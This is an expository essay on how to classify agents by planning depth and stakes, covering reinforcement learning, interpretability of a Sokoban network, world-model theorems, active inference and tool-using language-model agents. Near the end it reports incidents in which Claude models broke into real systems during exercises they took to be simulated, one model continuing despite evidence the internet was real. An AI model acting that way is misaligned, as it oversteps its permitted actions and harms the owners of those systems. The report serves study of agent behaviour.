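Engineers can read every number inside an artificial agent, which should make it easier to classify than a dish of neurons. Many such agents learn by reinforcement. They act, receive a numerical reward, and adjust themselves to get more of it. A model-free agent learns how much reward each action tends to bring. A model-based agent plans using a model, either learned or given, of what each action leads to.

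### Learning what an action is worth

Q-learning, a standard model-free method, stores a number Q(s, a) for every situation s and action a. The number estimates the total reward the agent will receive from then on. After taking action a, receiving reward r and arriving in situation s′, the agent makes this update:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value of any action available in the new situation. The learning rate, α, sets how far each experience moves the estimate, and the discount, γ, makes later rewards count for less. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value but occasionally tries another.

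Suppose this agent has three steps in the maze, where looking at a 90% reliable cue takes one step. Each meal gives a reward of 1, α is 0.1, and γ is 1. For simplicity, entering an arm counts as one action that brings all its meals, and the agent stores separate values for following the cue and going against it. All values start at 0. If the agent looks, follows the cue and finds two meals, the value of following rises to 0.2. The value of looking stays at 0, because the value of following was still 0 when the agent saw the cue. The next time the agent looks, the value of looking rises to 0.02.

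Over many trials, the value of following the cue approaches 1.8 and the value of going against it approaches 0.2. The value of looking first also approaches 1.8, while that of entering an arm immediately approaches 1.5, so the agent learns to look first. A planner that stored the cue's reliability and calculated how many meals each policy would bring would behave the same way, so someone who watched the two agents only after training couldn't tell them apart.

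Suppose the experimenter reverses the cue, so that it points to the wrong arm 90% of the time. A planner that learns of this from a message changes 0.9 to 0.1 in its model, works out that going against the cue will bring 1.8 meals, and goes against it on the next trial. The value-learner has no number for the cue's reliability, so the message changes nothing. It keeps following the cue, which lowers the value of following and, in turn, the value of looking. After nine more looks, the value of looking averages 1.44, less than the value of entering an arm at once. An agent that always took the highest-valued action would then stop looking. The value-learner can discover only through its occasional experiments that looking and then going against the cue would still bring 1.8 meals.

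Even without a message, the planner would probably recover sooner. Each time the cue misled it, it would lower its estimate of the cue's reliability and so predict a higher return from going against the cue, even if it had never done so.

This agent is mere by the test of whether action depends on comparing predicted consequences. Q(s, a) does predict future reward, and with γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still counts for 37% of its full value. But Q(s, a) summarises what the agent has already experienced, and it predicts only how much reward will come, not which events will bring it, so the agent can't recalculate it when one of those events changes.

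However, the reversal has to be new to the agent. A value-learner trained under both meanings of the cue could switch immediately between two sets of stored values, like a machine that stores a separate rule for each goal.

### Planning inside a model-free network

Unlike a table of values, a neural network might be able to store a plan, even if its training was model-free. "Model-free" describes how a network is trained, not what it computes afterwards. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes on to four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network has no built-in simulator of the game, but it runs three rounds of internal computation before each move.

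Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To look for plans, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, applied to the network's internal activity for one square of the board. Some probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto that square, if it ever did, and others predicted the direction in which a box would next leave it. Both kinds were far more accurate than probes given only the board, so the network's activity contained information about later moves that a simple classifier couldn't extract from the board itself.

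Across the whole board, these predictions formed paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, the network replaced an obvious but blocked route with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for the first five moves, the probes then predicted its later moves more accurately, as one would expect if the network was still refining its plan.

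They then tried to change the plan. In levels with a short and a long route, they altered the network's activity to mark squares on the short route as ones the player would never enter, and added a direction at the start of the long route. The player took the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on which of the network's three layers they altered, compared with 28% to 34% for random changes of similar size. Steering a box along the long route worked in 56% to 81% of attempts, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes. The marks on the short route stayed in place, which discouraged the player from turning back, but the network still had to find the rest of the long route, which a command for a single move would not have made it do.

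The evidence that the network evaluates its plans was weaker, since it came mostly from individual examples. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced the connections inside a network of the same design and worked out much of the missing mechanism. The network's activity is organised into 96 channels, each with one number for every square. They found that 59 of these channels hold planned paths, many tied to a particular direction of movement. Erasing what these 59 channels had carried over from the previous move lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

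The connections between path channels shift activity one square in the direction of a move, so they encode where that move would take the player or a box. Obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a path and cancels it. The network therefore contains part of a model of the game and uses it to reject plans that would fail. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of connection in four other separately trained networks. Strengthening these connections also let a network trained on 10 × 10 boards solve a 40 × 40 level.

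This network's choices depend on predicted consequences, so it is adaptive within Sokoban. It may also plan far ahead. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found a plan that predicted moves about 50 steps ahead. They also saw the player pace in cycles at the start of a level, which gave the network extra computation before it pushed a box.

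Sokoban may be an unusually favourable case, because the network's layout matches the grid of the game. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second game and a second type of network, but they leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

### What a capable agent must contain

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked whether an agent could become good at a wide range of tasks without learning a model. The answer depends on what counts as a model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for learned simulators, video generators and much else, and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing one. Richens and colleagues define it precisely as an estimate of the probability, P, that a given action in a given state leads to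 a given next state.

Their theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the state completely, and its choices are not random. Its goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or either-or combinations of such sequences. For every goal of this kind, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Anyone who can query such an agent can then recover each probability with an error of at most

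√(2 × P × (1 − P) / ((n − 1) × (1 − δ)))

In the proof, an experimenter offers the agent bets. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door with probability 0.9. The agent must first press a red or a blue button, then pull the lever 100 times. Red wins if the door opens at most k times, and blue wins if it opens more often. A competent agent picks the bet more likely to win, so as k rises from 0 to 100, its choice switches from blue to red at around 90. The experimenter can infer the probability from the value of k at which the choice switches, without examining the agent's internal workings.

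If P is 0.9 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.14 for goals of 11 sub-goals and 0.045 for goals of 101. The guarantee is weaker relative to P for rare events. If P is 0.01, the bound for 101 sub-goals is about 0.015, which is larger than P, so the agent could treat the event as impossible.

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes needs no such model. Its choices may show that one action is at least as likely to succeed as another, but this doesn't limit how high or low either probability could be. An agent needs a model only when its goals take several steps, which fits the idea that temporal depth and modelling go together.

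In one experiment, agents were trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The recovered probabilities nevertheless had a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

The theorem doesn't show that an agent plans. Richens and colleagues say that they prove only that a model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it. An enormous table that listed the right action for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem, and an experimenter could extract a model from it, but the table wouldn't compare anything. It would *be* a model in the way a fish's body is a model of water. The number of possible goals grows so fast with n that no real agent could store such a table, so an agent that succeeds at many unfamiliar goals probably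 calculates its answers, though the theorem doesn't prove this.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state, provided δ is below one half. Cifuentes points out that an agent could achieve a goal without being able to tell, because the goals refer to the real state of the environment. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying environment. Active inference usually expresses preferences as observations, so the extended theorem doesn't guarantee that a successful active inference agent contains a model of the environment that produces them.

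In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object to the assumption that one failure rate covers every goal. They prove that for any failure rate δ below 1, a suboptimal agent that responds only to its goal and the present state will exceed that rate on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore test an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. An online shopping agent, for example, might know exactly what happens when it submits a checkout form but have a false model of pages it never needs. This describes competence more realistically, but their procedure checks each estimate against the true probability, which an investigator outside a laboratory may not know.

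### Reward or preferred observations

Reinforcement learning gives an agent rewards, while active inference gives it preferred observations. The difference looks fundamental, but a method called control as inference turns rewards into probabilities. It adds a variable that records whether a step was "optimal", with

P(optimal | s, a) = exp(r(s, a))

The agent treats the exponential of each reward as the probability that the step is optimal, so rewards must be zero or negative. It then assumes that all its steps will be optimal and infers its actions from that assumption. In the maze, a reward of 0 for food and −2.197 for no food gives probabilities of 1 and 0.11. In active inference, preferences of 0.9 for food and 0.1 for no food have logarithms that also differ by 2.197, so food has the same relative value in both methods.

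Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, concluded that the two frameworks differ mainly in how they encode goals. Active inference builds goals into the prior probabilities of observations, while control as inference puts them in an extra variable and leaves the model of the environment unbiased. When they moved the preferences in active inference from the prior to the likelihood, its objective matched that of control as inference for fully observed environments. *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) started from optimal control and derived a formulation equivalent to active inference.

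The choice still affects behaviour, because the objective includes expected information gain only when the goals are in the prior. When they are in the extra variable, the agent explores only by varying its actions at random. But engineers can add an information bonus to a reinforcement learner and can use reinforcement-learning algorithms to solve active inference problems. Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, therefore regard a sharp separation between reinforcement learning and active inference as misleading.

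Wen (2025), in *The Missing Reward*, argues that active inference could free engineers from designing rewards by hand. He imagines a laboratory assistant told to finish an enzyme test efficiently. An indicator turns yellow, showing unexpected acid. An agent rewarded for speed might pour in a strong base and cause a dangerous splash. Engineers would have to foresee each accident like this and add a penalty for it. Wen's active inference agent measures the acidity first and then adds the base carefully, because this option has the lowest expected free energy.

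The agent is careful, however, because its preferences already include avoiding spills. Someone had to specify those preferences, and foreseeing which accidents an agent should prefer to avoid is the same work as foreseeing which to penalise. A planner that maximised only reward could also measure first. Wen also acknowledges that combinations of active inference and reinforcement learning have not matched pure reinforcement learning on problems as large as Go. De Vries argues more modestly that placing preferences inside the generative model avoids a separate layer of reward design. This may make an agent simpler to build, but it doesn't explain where the preferences come from.

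The reward function also doesn't determine what a trained agent will pursue. The Sokoban network lost 0.1 points for every move, yet Taufeeque and colleagues found that the activity in its path channels did not track the length of a plan. The network usually took the shorter of two routes because that one tended to connect to the target first, and they exploited this to make it take the longer one. Finding out what an agent's choices depend on therefore requires examining the agent as well as its reward function.

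### Placing the agents

An agent with a learned world model is harder to classify than a simple value-learner or planner, because such agents differ in when they use the model. Some consult it before acting, as MuZero does when it searches through possible sequences of moves before choosing a move. Others use it only during training, to generate simulated experience from which they learn values or habits. If someone corrected the model of an agent of this second kind after the cue was reversed, its behaviour would not change until it had trained with the corrected model.

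*World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes foraging agents that represent distance and the scarcity of food in a patch, and compares their behaviour with planning in animals. An experimenter could test whether such an agent plans as it forages by lowering a patch's yield in the agent's model and seeing whether the agent avoids that patch at once, without further training.

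| Agent | Depth | Stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Value-learner with a table | Mere; no horizon, however distant the rewards it learned from | None; a missed meal only lowers a stored number |
| Planner with a supplied model | Adaptive; three steps in the maze | None; it runs equally well without food |
| Agent that consults a learned model before acting | Adaptive; as far ahead as its predictions affect its choice | None in a simulation, where a starved forager can start again |
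| Agent that uses a learned model only in training | Mere when it acts, unless its network has learned to plan | None, for the same reason |
| Sokoban network | Adaptive; perhaps 50 moves | None; the network survives an unsolved level |

Both good and poor results change an agent's policy during training, so the fact that poor results cause the algorithm to overwrite the policy doesn't show that the agent's existence is at stake. In Q-learning, for example, an unexpectedly large reward alters the stored values as much as an equally unexpected loss. Once engineers stop training, neither changes the policy. If a value-learner and a planner each controlled a robot that had to recharge, they would have the same thing at stake but differ in depth.

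## Language models and agents that use tools

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Developers turn this network into a chat assistant by training it further on conversations and on people's ratings of its replies. They turn the assistant into an agent by letting it call tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes tools as the main bridge between a model's reasoning and its actions in the outside world.

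All three systems can use the same network, so asking whether "a language model" is adaptive makes little sense unless we say which system we mean.

### Three boundaries around one network

| System | Sensory states | Active states | What persists between steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text predictor | The text so far | Probabilities for the next token | Only the fixed weights |
| Chat model in one conversation | The user's messages | The words of its replies | The conversation |
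| Agent with tools and memory | Tool results and messages | Tool calls and messages | The record of the run and any memory files |

The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they normally stay fixed once the model is in use. A text predictor therefore begins every prediction in the same condition, like the factory program without its file. During training the weights do change, so on that slower timescale they are internal states that track regularities in text. But the network's predictions don't affect which document comes next. This makes it close to what Friston and colleagues call an inert particle, which has no active states.

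Including the conversation is like including the file. Suppose someone mentions in their first message that they have a six-year-old, and in their fifth asks for an explanation of photosynthesis to read aloud. The fifth message doesn't mention the child's age, but the reply will probably suit a six-year-old. If the first message had mentioned a class of undergraduates instead, the reply would probably be different. So the conversation carries information that the latest message lacks, and editing it changes what the model does. It is harder to check whether the model revises its guesses roughly as Bayes' rule requires, because few conversations have a known correct posterior.

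A chat model's own words also become part of what it reads. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) compares this to delusions of control, in which people cannot tell their own actions from outside influences. Developers help by marking who wrote each turn. But if a developer inserts a sentence into the assistant's side of the conversation, the network has only the sentence's style and content as clues that it came from somewhere else.

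With an agent, the software around the network also matters. In an experiment by Dutta and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote product descriptions for simulated customers who had unstated preferences about tone, length and format. A separate program decided whether to ask about a preference first, by weighing its uncertainty about the answer against the number of tokens the question would use. On 24 test tasks, nine descriptions passed an automatic check when the program could ask up to two questions, compared with one when it asked none. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions but never chose a question, so the system selects actions for the information they would bring only if its boundary includes the program as well as the network.

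### Learning without acting

A language model usually learns from text that its developers collected, whereas an animal gets much of its experience by moving around. In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024) argue that this difference is fundamental. Brains and generative AI both rely on generative models, but an animal's model has to capture and control what the animal senses as a result of its actions. Each action also tests the model. They consider this testing essential to genuine understanding, and call the models in generative AI passive because those models develop without it.

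Three of the five authors took the argument further in *Shared worlds, shared minds* (Pezzulo, Parr and Friston, 2025). They point out that a language model in training can't choose what to read or ignore, whereas even seeing usually begins with an action, such as an eye movement. Organisms also sense the condition of their own bodies, so their models include what is good or bad for them. Even primitive organisms have mechanisms for distinguishing the effects of their own movements from events in the world.

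Learning from records may be a problem because predicting what usually accompanies an action is different from predicting what the action will do. In an invented example, half of a hospital's patients are severely ill. A drug reduces their risk of death from 50% to 40%, and everyone else's from 10% to 5%. Doctors give it to nine in ten of the severe cases and one in ten of the others. If the records leave out severity, the death rate in them is 36.5% for patients who took the drug and 14% for those who did not. A system that had learned only to predict these records would predict more deaths among patients on the drug, and might advise against it, even though 22.5% of all patients would die if everyone took it, compared with 30% if nobody did.

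But a network can also learn about interventions from text. If it was trained on the report of a randomised drug trial, it may predict the drug's effect correctly without having treated anyone. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston accept that agency might be unnecessary if the dataset is large and diverse enough. They also give the example of a digital sports coach that learns which advice helps athletes, so they do not think learning from action requires a body.

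Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, define passive training more exactly, as training on data that someone other than the learner selected. They acknowledge that an interactive stage, typically much shorter, can follow. They say it is unclear whether mainly passive training will face fundamental limits, or which features of biological learning are essential.

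This caution is sensible. But the argument concerns where a model came from, while whether a system is adaptive depends on how it uses its model. A planner that has learned nothing can be adaptive in a maze, using a model that a programmer supplied. Passive training is a reason to expect some of a language model's predictions about its own actions to be wrong, but it doesn't show that the model makes no such predictions.

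### The missing loop

Kulveit and colleagues responded to *Generating meaning*, which was online by 2023, by arguing that the passivity of language models is a matter of degree. They treat a model's outputs as active states. People carry out plans a model writes, other software takes its text as input, and its sentences end up on web pages. Some of these effects reach the training text of later models. On this account, language models already act but mostly fail to perceive the effects of their actions. Developers were training a new generation only about once a year, and little of what a model did after release fed back into that training.

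They expect a faster loop to make models more aware of themselves. They ask us to imagine someone whose only sensory input is pictures from dozens of security cameras. Knowing their own hair colour would help this person find themselves in them, but waving a hand would work much better.

Kulveit and colleagues predicted three ways of closing the loop, from loosest to tightest:

- A model's published text enters the training data of its successor.
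- Developers fine-tune later versions on users' conversations with the model.
- The model learns continuously, with its outputs and users' responses updating it directly.

They also described partial versions that already existed, such as learning within a conversation, searching the web, and training in environments where a model's actions affect its reward.

Tool use and training on agent tasks have mainly developed these partial versions. An agent that runs a test, reads the error message and corrects its code perceives the effect of its action almost at once. But its weights stay the same, so it keeps the lesson only as long as the record of the run or a memory file lasts. Training on agent tasks changes the weights. *WMLLM* (2026) describes an agent that predicts the outcome of each proposed solution before acting and learns partly from its prediction errors. But this learning happens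 in a training environment, whereas all three predicted routes feed a model's use after release back into training. Developers take the second route when they train on records of users' sessions with an agent. Tool use makes those records more informative because they include the effects of the agent's actions.

Kulveit and colleagues further predicted that closing the loop would lead models to change the world to fit their predictions. Whether this follows depends on the kind of training. Suppose a model often describes a certain café as "tucked away" and thousands of bloggers copy the phrase. The phrase will appear more often in the next model's training data, and that model will predict it with more confidence. But ordinary training on text only fits the weights to the documents it is given. It does not reinforce weights for having made those documents easier to predict. Reinforcement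 learning does reinforce weights that produce actions with rewarded results. An agent can therefore learn from it to change its surroundings, but it learns to make the changes that earn reward, whether or not they match its original predictions.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku uses foresight, even though it produces one token at a time. They identified features inside the network, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how these influenced its output.

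In one test, the researchers gave the model a line of verse ending in "grab it" and had it write a rhyming second line. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it wrote the first word of that line, which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". The feature affected the words leading up to the final word as well as the final word itself, which a command to write a particular word next would not have done.

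The rhyming experiment is the most direct kind of evidence for foresight, but it shows the model anticipating only its own text. A network that predicts other people's poems benefits from guessing the rhyme early, because the guess helps it predict the words in between. When the network generates text from its own predictions, the same guess serves as a plan. The experiment doesn't show that the model considers how a reader would respond to either rhyme.

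Planning of this kind may also depend on model size. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) looked for computation that a network performs at one token only because it will be useful at later ones. They found little sign of it in small language models but more in larger ones. In the small models, information useful for the next token was mostly useful for later tokens too.

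### Twenty questions against an optimal player

In conversation, a model can also reduce its uncertainty by asking questions. Dutta and colleagues used a version of Twenty Questions to measure how efficiently models do this. A program picks an item at random from a table, and the model asks about one listed attribute per turn. Since the answers are always true, anyone with the table can work out exactly which items remain possible. When n items remain, the uncertainty is log₂ n bits (one bit equals 0.693 nats).

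In a sample game with 25 places, the uncertainty starts at 4.64 bits. The model's question is whether the place is coastal, and the answer "no" leaves nine places, or 3.17 bits. Before the answer, the expected gain from this question was 0.94 bits. The maximum for a yes-or-no question is 1 bit, when it divides the list exactly in half.

Dutta and colleagues tested seven models from four developers: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro, and xAI's Grok 4. The yes-or-no games used lists of 25 or 100 places, cars or animals. Other games used 100, 200 or 300 abstract objects with eight attributes, such as colour and material, and up to five values for each attribute. In these games, the models faced 30 hidden targets for each set size. The models started a new session for each target and had no tools or scratchpad.

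The standard of comparison was a program that always asks the best possible question. Let C be the set of remaining items, and let each possible answer v to a question leave a smaller set, Cᵥ. The lowest average number of further questions is

Cost(C) = the minimum over questions of [1 + the sum over v of (|Cᵥ| / |C|) × Cost(Cᵥ)]

where |C| is the number of items in C. The cost is zero when one item remains or when no question can separate those that do. The program works out the costs of small sets and uses them to find the costs of larger ones. Even with ideal attributes, the average can't be lower than 4.72 yes-or-no questions for 25 items, or 6.72 for 100.

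Finding the best question can require looking beyond the next answer. Suppose eight animals differ in whether they fly, swim and come out at night, with each combination occurring once. "Does it fly?" and "Does it do at least two of the three?" both halve the list, so each gives exactly one bit of information. A player that considered only the next answer would have no reason to prefer either question. After the question about flying, asking about the other two attributes always identifies the animal, for a total of three questions. After the other question, asking about any single attribute separates one of the four remaining animals from the other three, so the average total is 3.25.

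All seven models steadily narrowed the list but asked more questions than the optimal player. These results give little evidence about foresight. Any question that divides the list narrows it, so a player that chose such questions at random would make steady progress. A player that always picked the most informative next question could also need more questions than the optimal player. The published results compare the models only with the optimal player.

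The models might also have asked unnecessary questions because they lost track of which items remained, a likely problem with 300 objects and no scratchpad. It is also unclear whether they were given the table at the start. The prompt templates list the attributes but not the table, yet in the sample game the model correctly counts nine remaining places, which would be hard without it. If the models lacked the table, part of their shortfall reflects missing information. Games like the one with the eight animals would test depth better, because the two openings differ only in what they make possible later.

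The study provides even less evidence about the agents now in use. The seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and Dutta and colleagues note that in real products, tools can store the list of candidates and filter it exactly. An agent that can run code could write a program that plays optimally, then ask the questions it selects. The whole system would then look ahead to the end of the game, even if the network inside it never looked past the next answer.

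### Do agents predict what their tools will do?

Tool calls can have effects that are hard or impossible to reverse, which gives an agent more reason to predict them. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) describes a method for training agents to do so. A reactive agent chooses an action, a, based on the present state, s, with probabilities π(a | s). The trained agent first produces z, a short summary of the consequences it anticipates, and then acts according to π(a | s, z). If z influences the choice, the reactive agent corresponds to mere active inference and the trained agent to adaptive active inference. An experimenter could test for this influence by changing z from "the upload will succeed" to "the upload will overwrite the customer's data" and checking whether the agent still makes the upload.

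How well models can make such predictions depends on the setting. *MLE-World* (2026) presents a language model that reads a program for a machine-learning experiment and predicts what running it would print, including any error and the resulting score. This is a favourable case because each program is self-contained. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out that the state of a realistic environment may be too large to fit into one prompt. For example, when a model has to predict the effect of deleting a file, the prompt may not include another file that depends on it. According to *WMLLM*, earlier tests show that language models predict well over short horizons but less reliably over long ones.

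Predicting a tool's exact response may also be the wrong goal. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) cites the theorem that sufficiently general agents must contain world models, but argues that an agent needs feedback that helps it solve its task, not a reconstruction of its environment. Its method relates the agent's decisions to future progress on the task, so the agent can revise poor decisions before carrying them out. An agent that does this might pass the test for adaptive inference even if it couldn't predict what would appear on the screen.

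Agents don't always use good predictions when they have access to them. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models that process both images and text try out actions in a simulator. For tasks such as moving through rooms, controlling a robot arm and playing Sokoban, the simulator was a copy of the real environment, so its predictions were accurate. Most models still did worse on average with access to it; the GPT-5 family was the exception. Across all the tests, which also included questions about pictures, some models used simulation in fewer than 1% of cases, and models misused the predicted outcomes in about 15%.

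Larger GPT models called the simulator less often than smaller ones. They may have relied on their own predictions instead, so low use doesn't prove a lack of foresight. But any such predictions were not good enough in Sokoban, where GPT-5 succeeded only 6% of the time without the simulator. Qian and colleagues distinguish producing a plan from anticipating how the environment will respond. For example, a household robot may sensibly plan to open a window to let out smoke but fail to foresee that the wind will blow loose papers into a spill.

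An agent's written reasoning doesn't reliably show what its actions depend on. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during exercises that their instructions described as simulated. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its stated belief about its surroundings therefore influenced its actions less than its reasoning suggested.

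The runs in these incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, but a long run does not require temporal depth. A bacterium, for example, can swim for hours while comparing conditions over only the last few seconds.

### What would an agent gather evidence for?

An animal has a single body that predicts, acts, and dies if things go badly enough. A language-model agent has several parts that could count as the "self" in self-evidencing, and they last for different lengths of time.

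The weights usually last longest. Many copies of them may run at once, and a conversation normally doesn't change them. Kulveit and colleagues mention the idea that a lineage of models could be one agent, and say that successive models would have to be similar enough to identify with one another. A useful model is more likely to have successors, so the future of the lineage depends on what its members do. The same is true of wheat, which farmers keep sowing because people eat it. For the lineage's existence to be at stake in the fuller sense, its members would also have to notice threats to it and respond.

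The running process has a more definite limit. Suppose an agent has 100,000 tokens left and uses 2,000 on each step. It can take 50 more steps, but only 10 if it starts reading whole files at 10,000 tokens a step. An agent that detects this and switches to reading extracts is responding to how fast it is approaching its limit, as an adaptive cell does. But reaching the limit destroys nothing. Someone can raise the allowance a month later and restart the agent from the saved record, just as someone can recharge the robot with a flat battery. A successful agent also stops as soon as it finishes its task, so prolonging the process may be a sign of failure.

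The persona, the character that the model presents in conversation, fits the circle of model and evidence more closely. Suppose the network starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the assistant's side of a conversation comes from a careful speaker rather than a careless one. Suppose also that a careful reply is twice as likely from a careful speaker, and a careless reply twice as likely from a careless one. After three careful replies, the odds have risen to 32 to 1. The persona's own words are evidence for it and make another careful reply more likely, much as smoking makes the smoker more likely to smoke again. But nothing material decays when the persona lapses. If someone replaced the three replies with careless ones, the odds would fall to 1 to 2, and a new conversation would still begin at 4 to 1.

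Finally, an agent may gather evidence that its task is succeeding. A coding agent that edits a program until all its tests pass makes its observations fit the outcome it was aiming for. Anthropic found no sign that the agents in the four incidents had goals beyond the assigned task, so the task is the best-supported account of what they were pursuing. But success, as with a chess program that predicts it will win, is evidence for a prediction about the task and not for the agent's continued existence. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues draw a similar contrast with organisms, which have needs and goals from the outset, while developers typically add goals to AI systems later.

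### Placing the three systems

| System | Depth | Stakes | Evidence that would change the placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text predictor | Mere when it predicts other people's text; can look ahead by about a line when writing verse | None; a poor prediction leaves it intact | It chooses words by what a reader would do in response |
| Chat model in one conversation | Provisionally adaptive within its own text; unknown for the user's responses | None; a saved conversation can resume at any time | It prefers the better of two questions that are equally informative at first |
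| Agent with tools and memory | Adaptive in tasks where changing its forecast changes its action; horizon varies by task | A run can end early, but can usually restart from its record | It ignores its forecasts, or its loss becomes irreversible |

The agent's entry for depth is conditional because the same agent may consult a forecast before one tool call and act from habit at the next. The agent's stakes depend less on its network than on how people run it. If it had to earn the money for its own server and nobody kept a copy of its weights or memory, a bad decision could end it permanently. A backup would remove that risk without changing how far ahead the agent plans.
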